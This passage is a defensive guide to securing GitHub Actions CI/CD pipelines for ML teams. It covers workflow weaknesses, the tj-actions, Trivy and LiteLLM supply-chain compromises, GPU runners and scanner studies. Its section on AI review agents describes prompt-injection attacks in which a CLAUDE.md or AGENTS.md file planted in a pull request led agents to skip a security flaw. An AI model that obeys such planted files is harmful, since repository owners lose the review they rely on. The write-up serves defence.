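The second value is the CUDA version PyTorch was built for, which can be compared with what the cluster's driver supports. Authentication tests can run here too, using vLLM's CPU version and a very small model. Scanning model files doesn't need a GPU either, since Ali and Case ran their scans on virtual machines with four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory.

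3. When the driver, toolkit or CUDA version changes, use one GPU. Start the container, generate a short answer and run cmax's test for the toolkit flaw. Half an hour costs $1.50 at $3 per GPU-hour. A failure at this stage usually means that two versions don't match.

4. Before a release that changes drivers, firmware or the fabric, test several machines together. SemiAnalysis' full set of tests needs at least four. The performance tests take a few hours and the reliability tests a few days. Four servers with eight GPUs each cost $96 an hour, so four hours cost $384 and two days cost $4,608.

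Suppose a team makes 200 changes a month. Testing each one on four servers for four hours would cost $76,800. If only 40 of the changes need one GPU for half an hour and two need the four servers for four hours, the total is $828, plus the cost of the ordinary runners.

The savings depend on sending each change to the right test. A rule based on file names can fail, because an update to an ordinary Python library may also change the PyTorch and CUDA versions. The pipeline should instead compare the versions from step 2 with those of the last release, and test on a GPU whenever they differ.

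## Securing the CI/CD pipeline itself

The pipeline that runs these scans is also a target because it holds credentials, runs code from outsiders and can put new software on production servers. In March 2026 attackers took over Trivy, one of the scanners described above, and used it to steal credentials from the pipelines that ran it.

### What a pipeline exposes

Most of the published evidence concerns GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service. A project keeps its workflow files in `.github/workflows`. Each file defines one or more jobs, and each job is a series of steps on one runner. A step either runs a command or calls an action, a ready-made program often from a stranger's repository.

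GitHub gives every job a temporary access token for the repository, called GITHUB_TOKEN. A job can also receive secrets, such as the password for a package index or a cloud account. All the steps of a job share a machine, so an action that only checks spelling may be able to read the credentials another step uses to deploy. In an AI company, those credentials may give access to the model store or the GPU cluster.

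### Four weaknesses in workflow files

In these excerpts, COMMIT_HASH stands for the 40-character fingerprint of one exact version of a repository.

#### Actions referenced by movable tags

Most workflows choose an action's version by its tag, a label such as v1. Anyone with write access to the action's repository can move the tag to different code, and every workflow that uses the tag will run that code the next time it starts.

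```
# Movable
- uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@0.35.0

# Fixed
- uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@57a97c7e7821a5776cebc9bb87c984fa69cba8f1 # 0.35.0
```

A pinned action doesn't receive security fixes automatically, so someone has to review and merge updates, which tools such as Dependabot can propose. Pinning also doesn't cover other actions that the pinned one calls by tag.

A commit hash can also refer to code from outside the project. Anyone can make a fork, which is a copy of a repository, and GitHub displays the fork's commits under the original project's name. A reviewer should therefore open each new commit and reject it if GitHub warns that it doesn't belong to any branch of the repository.

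#### Excessive token permissions

If a workflow sets no permissions, its token gets the repository's default permissions. In older repositories, the default is often read and write access, so a malicious step could change the source code.

```
# Too broad
permissions: write-all

# Enough for most tests
permissions:
  contents: read
```

Once a workflow file lists some permissions, the token loses all the others. A job that publishes releases can have `contents: write` in its own block. If a step then fails with "Resource not accessible by integration", it needs one more permission. The usual mistake is to restore `write-all` instead of adding only that permission.

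This setting doesn't limit personal access tokens, which developers create themselves and which may work in every repository they can change. GitHub's checkout action, which copies the repository to the runner, also stores the job's token there for later steps unless the workflow sets `persist-credentials: false`.

#### Privileged triggers

A trigger is the event that starts a workflow. When an outsider proposes a change from a fork, a workflow started by `pull_request` cannot access the project's secrets. A workflow started by `pull_request_target` can, which is useful for tasks such as labelling but dangerous if the workflow also runs the proposed code.

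```
# Dangerous
on: pull_request_target
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@COMMIT_HASH
        with:
          ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
      - run: ./mvnw test

# Corrected
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@COMMIT_HASH
        with:
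          persist-credentials: false
      - run: ./mvnw test
```

Tests that need a secret will now fail on pull requests from outsiders, so the project has to run those tests after a maintainer has read and merged the change. The project can check the fix by storing a dummy secret, having the workflow print its length, and opening a pull request from a second account's fork. The printed length should be 0.

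#### Outside text inserted into commands

GitHub replaces an expression in double braces with its value before the shell reads the command, so a pull request's title inserted this way can end the intended command and begin another.

```
# Dangerous
- run: echo "Checking ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"

# Corrected
- env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
  run: echo "Checking $TITLE"
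```

In the corrected version, the shell treats the title as text. The same applies to branch names, issue text and comments. A title with one double quotation mark is a harmless test. The dangerous version stops with a syntax error, while the corrected one displays the mark.

### The tj-actions compromise

In March 2025, attackers took over tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Action that lists the files a change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Gil, Hahami and colleagues, traces the attack to a single pull request three months earlier.

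| Date | What the attackers did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Stole a personal access token from a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds faults in Java programs | A workflow with `pull_request_target` ran a build script they had changed |
| 11 March 2025, 10:50 | Invited their own account to the main SpotBugs repository and pushed a workflow that collected its secrets | The stolen token worked there too |
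| 11 March, 18:42 | Moved the v1 tag of reviewdog/action-setup to malicious code | One of the secrets was the token of a maintainer of both projects |
| Between 11 and 14 March | Stole a token with write access to changed-files | The project's own workflow called the reviewdog action through another action |
| 14 March, 15:10 | Stole a token from agentkit, a project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase | Its workflow used changed-files by tag and had `write-all` permissions |
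| 14 March, 16:57 | Moved every tag of changed-files to malicious code | They still had write access |

The SpotBugs maintainer had put the token into the workflow on 28 November to get around a technical problem. The attackers waited 95 days after the theft before using it. If the token had been set to expire after 90 days, it would have stopped working by then.

They also left few traces. The branch with the malicious SpotBugs workflow existed for one second, and the reviewdog tag pointed to the malicious code for less than two hours. GitHub's audit log doesn't record tag changes for organisations on its free plan.

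Coinbase removed its workflow 87 minutes after the theft and told the investigators that the attack had done no damage. Twenty minutes later the attackers moved all the tags. They may have given up on their original target, but Gil and colleagues do not settle on a motive. It is also unclear why the final version wrote the stolen secrets into each victim's log, which soon exposed the attack.

The secrets appeared in the logs, encoded twice in Base64, and anyone can read the logs of a public repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise* reports 218 affected repositories. This is far fewer than 23,000, probably because the malicious code ran only in workflows that started during the attack and referenced the action by a tag. According to Wiz, GitHub users could not access the action's repository from about 10:30 on 15 March.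 Wiz saw no secrets sent to an outside server.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066* lists every tag from v1 to v45.0.7 as affected, so staying on an old version gave no protection. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) advised organisations to find every workflow that had used either action on the affected days and replace all exposed secrets.

### Trivy and LiteLLM in 2026

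Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the attack on Trivy, which Aqua maintains. In late February attackers used a misconfigured workflow to steal a privileged token. Aqua began replacing its credentials on 1 March but took several days to finish. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, the attackers may have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

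On 19 March the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags of Trivy's main action and published a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4. The version was available for about three hours and the altered action for about twelve, according to GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory. The attackers still had access on 22 March, when they published two malicious container images.

The altered script first collected secrets and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. The attackers had also copied the authors, dates and descriptions of the original commits. The new commits' lack of GitHub's signature was one of the few visible differences.

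Aqua gives two reasons why one tag, 0.35.0, was not altered. GitHub's immutable releases, which are meant to prevent later changes, protected it, and it already pointed to the commit on which the attackers based their own. If the second reason is correct, the incident doesn't show that immutable releases work. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags, so Aqua recommends relying on commit hashes instead.

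LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy. LiteLLM's developers believe their own compromise five days later began with this scan, according to *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a copy of their notice from METU, a university. Dholakia and Jaff report in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the malicious LiteLLM packages were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it could also spread to Kubernetes clusters.

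LiteLLM's official container image was safe in March because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies. On 30 March the developers released a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). But on 21 October the release pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0, this time with a container image as well (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, *Contained*, 2026). Isolation evidently didn't remove every route into the pipeline.

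A scanner needs to read code but rarely needs permission to publish, so it should run in a separate job, on a separate runner, without deployment secrets. The waiting period recommended earlier for new releases would have kept out the malicious Trivy 0.69.4 and both LiteLLM packages from March. It would not have helped against the moved tags, because the version numbers in the workflows stayed the same.

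### Self-hosted GPU runners

GitHub starts a new virtual machine for each job on its standard runners. Teams that need particular GPUs often connect their own machine instead, as a self-hosted runner. Files and programs can stay on that machine between jobs by default, and the machine may be on the same network as the model store and the training cluster.

In 2023 the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski demonstrated the risk on PyTorch's runners. After they got a trivial correction accepted, PyTorch's settings let them run code from their pull requests without approval. Their program stayed on a self-hosted runner after its job ended and could collect the credentials of later jobs. They could have used those credentials to tamper with PyTorch's releases, but they reported the problem instead.

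The Trivy malware was written to read secrets from memory on GitHub's own runners and to search more than 50 locations on self-hosted ones for login keys, cloud credentials and Kubernetes settings. These tend to accumulate on machines that stay in use for a long time.

A GPU runner is safer as a virtual machine used for only one job. The operator creates the machine from a clean image, registers it with GitHub's `--ephemeral` option and deletes it after the job. Deleting it is necessary because the option removes only the registration and leaves files on the machine. Using a new container on a permanent host for each job is less safe, because a flaw in the container toolkit could expose the host.

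A GPU machine that runs CI jobs should have no stored credentials and no route to production systems. Pull requests from outsiders should run on ordinary runners. A runner group can limit the GPU machines to chosen private repositories. If a project has to test outside code on a GPU, a maintainer should read the code first.

If a new machine takes five minutes to start, each job wastes $0.25 per GPU at $3 per GPU-hour, so the 40 monthly GPU tests in the earlier example would cost an extra $10 a month. Building the automation costs more, and the clean image needs regular driver updates. A team can test the arrangement by having one job write a file outside its working directory and checking that several later jobs can't find it.

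### How well workflow scanners work

Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared nine scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. To measure accuracy, they read 54 of the workflows and labelled 448 weaknesses by hand, 330 of which were actions or other dependencies without a fixed version.

The table converts some of their results into counts that are easier to plan with. For every 100 real weaknesses, a scanner with precision p and recall r finds 100r and raises 100r × (1 − p) ÷ p false alarms.

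| Scanner | Weaknesses | Precision | Recall | Found per 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | Seven types that both zizmor and poutine cover | 0.23 | 0.59 | 59 | 198 |
| poutine | The same seven | 0.57 | 0.11 | 11 | 8 |
| scorecard | Unpinned dependencies | 0.89 | 0.98 | 98 | 12 |
| scharf | Unpinned dependencies | 0.99 | 0.90 | 90 | 1 |
| pinny | Unpinned dependencies | 0.99 | 0.87 | 87 | 1 |
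| frizbee | Unpinned dependencies | 1.00 | 0.73 | 73 | 0 |
| zizmor | Unpinned dependencies | 1.00 | 0.14 | 14 | 0 |

The seven shared types include token permissions, privileged triggers and inserted text. The first two rows are rough estimates because they are based on only 71 labelled weaknesses, three of which were privileged triggers. The difference between the two scanners is still too large to be due to chance.

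Fares and colleagues recommend starting with poutine and actionlint, which mainly finds syntax errors in workflows, and letting both block changes. This keeps false alarms low, but poutine missed almost nine in ten of the weaknesses it covers. Running zizmor as well, without letting it block changes, would find many more, but the team would have to read its reports. Speed is hardly an obstacle, since most of the scanners took less than half a second per workflow, although Semgrep, which looks for inserted text and privileged triggers, took 28 seconds.

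### Why another study rates zizmor much higher

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, measured zizmor's precision at 96.8 per cent and its recall at 99.1 per cent on 200 randomly chosen workflow files.

Fares and colleagues tested the June 2025 version of the zizmor scanner, while Ma and colleagues used a later version, 1.24.1. The older version reported unpinned actions only from third parties, which helps explain its recall of 0.14. It would not have reported Ma and colleagues' main example of a weakness, a movable tag on GitHub's own checkout action.

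The samples also differed. Fares and colleagues chose their 54 workflows from large companies to cover many structures and risks. Ma and colleagues drew theirs from a much wider set of projects, where simple files with common weaknesses may be easier to judge.

The definition of a weakness probably matters most. Fares and colleagues labelled each file themselves, then compared their labels with the scanner's findings. Ma and colleagues checked whether each of zizmor's findings was correct, then looked for anything it had missed. People who begin with a scanner's findings are more likely to accept its definition of a weakness.

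Zizmor reported 3,620 artifact integrity problems in the 2,722 workflows, where a pipeline stores files or passes them on without checking them. That is about 72 for every 54 workflows, but Fares and colleagues confirmed only seven in their 54. If zizmor reported these problems at its usual rate there, they account for almost half of the roughly 140 false alarms behind its precision of 0.23.

Both results may therefore be right. Zizmor seems to apply its own rules accurately, but many of its findings are not what an independent reviewer would call a weakness. The lower figure is better for estimating how long a team will need to review the findings.

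### Fixes that don't reach release branches

Many projects keep a separate branch for each released version, with its own copy of the workflow files. Ma and colleagues identified 69,865 fixes to workflows on main branches and checked whether the projects' release branches had them too. Of 474,490 release branches, 36.1 per cent didn't contain the workflow and 47.3 per cent still had the weakness that had been fixed on the main branch. That is 74 per cent of the release branches that contained the workflow.

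When maintainers did deliberately carry a fix over to another branch, the median delay was 243 days, partly because of the amount of work involved. The affected projects had an average of 31 unfixed branches each, and on 60.5 per cent of those branches the place where the fix belonged no longer existed in the same form. In a test, copying the change over unmodified worked for only 18 per cent of the files.

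The 47.3 per cent figure depends on how zizmor classifies workflows, and an old workflow does no harm until something triggers it. The maintainers' responses are a useful check. Ma and colleagues reported 176 cases and received 106 answers. Maintainers confirmed the weakness in 44 answers, said they no longer maintained the branch in 34, and thought the weakness didn't apply in 22. Of the 16 completed fixes, 14 deleted the branch, which is often the easiest option.

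This command lists the actions without a fixed version on every branch of a repository, after `git fetch` has updated the local copy:

```
git grep -n 'uses:' \
  $(git for-each-ref --format='%(refname)' refs/remotes/origin) \
  -- .github/workflows | grep -vE '@(sha256:)?[0-9a-f]{40}|uses: *\./'
```

### AI agents in pipelines

Some projects let an AI agent review every pull request. The agent has access to the repository's token while it reads text from strangers, and that text may contain instructions for it. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 such attacks in real GitHub workflows with agents from four providers. At least one serious attack worked against each provider.

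The most effective attack added a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where project owners normally leave instructions for the agent. The workflow copied the file from the pull request, and the agent treated it as the owner's. In one test, the file contained an instruction not to comment on certain comparisons, and the agent missed a security flaw that it reported without the file. Two of the nine models resisted these attacks. Newer models may do better, but each test had only five runs, so an attack that failed all five times could still have a fairly high chance of success.

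Setting `persist-credentials: false` reduced the number of successful attacks from nine to six, and all five ordinary reviews still worked. Restricting the agent's tools and removing such instruction files as well left two attacks, but one of the five ordinary reviews then failed. A review agent needs few permissions:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
  pull-requests: write
```

The second line lets the agent comment but could also let it approve changes, so the owner should turn off the repository setting that allows approval. The agent should have no command shell and no secret except a model key with a low spending limit, and it should take its instructions from the main branch. A person still has to approve the change, because these limits don't prevent the agent from being misled about the code.

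### A hardening procedure

The order puts openings that any stranger can use before those that require a stolen credential.

1. List every workflow on every branch, along with the secrets it can use and a person responsible for it. Delete workflows and branches that nobody needs, after saving the last commit of each branch under an archive tag. If a release later fails because a workflow is missing, the list of owners was wrong.

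2. Remove privileged triggers and inserted text. Search the workflow files for `pull_request_target`, `workflow_run` and `issue_comment`, and for expressions in double braces inside `run` steps. Then require approval before workflows run for any outside contributor, not just for new ones. This delays contributors, and it works only if the maintainer also reads changes to build scripts, since the SpotBugs attackers hid their code in one.

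3. Reduce token permissions. Make read access the default for the whole organisation, and add further permissions to single jobs. Expect a few failed jobs in the first week. A search for `write-all` every month shows whether someone has undone the change.

4. Pin every action to a commit hash. Frizbee, pinny and scharf can do this automatically, but they use whatever commit the tag points to at that moment. If attackers have just moved the tag, the tool will pin their code, so compare each commit with the project's published release first. Afterwards, let updates wait a few days unless they fix a serious flaw.

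5. Separate the job that publishes or deploys. Give it its own runner, and store its secrets in a GitHub environment that only the main branch can use and that requires a second person's approval. Where the cloud provider supports it, replace stored keys with credentials that GitHub requests for each job and that expire soon afterwards. To test this, push a new branch with a workflow that asks for a dummy secret in the same environment. GitHub should refuse, which would have made the one-second branch at SpotBugs much less useful.

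6. Move GPU jobs to machines that exist for one job. Until this is ready, disconnect self-hosted runners from public repositories. If developers complain about waiting, keep a few clean machines ready instead of reusing old ones.

7. Scan the workflow files after each change. Let poutine and one of the pinning scanners block, and review zizmor's findings separately, starting with triggers and inserted text. Put the four weaknesses from this section into a workflow on a private test branch and see which ones the scanners report. Anything they miss has to go on the reviewers' checklist.

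8. Practise replacing the credentials. In a real incident, stop the pipelines, revoke every old credential and only then create new ones, so that an intruder can't use an old one to steal its replacement. Deployments will stop in the meantime, so measure how long this takes and agree beforehand who may order it. Try each old credential at the end. One that still works was probably missing from the list in the first step.
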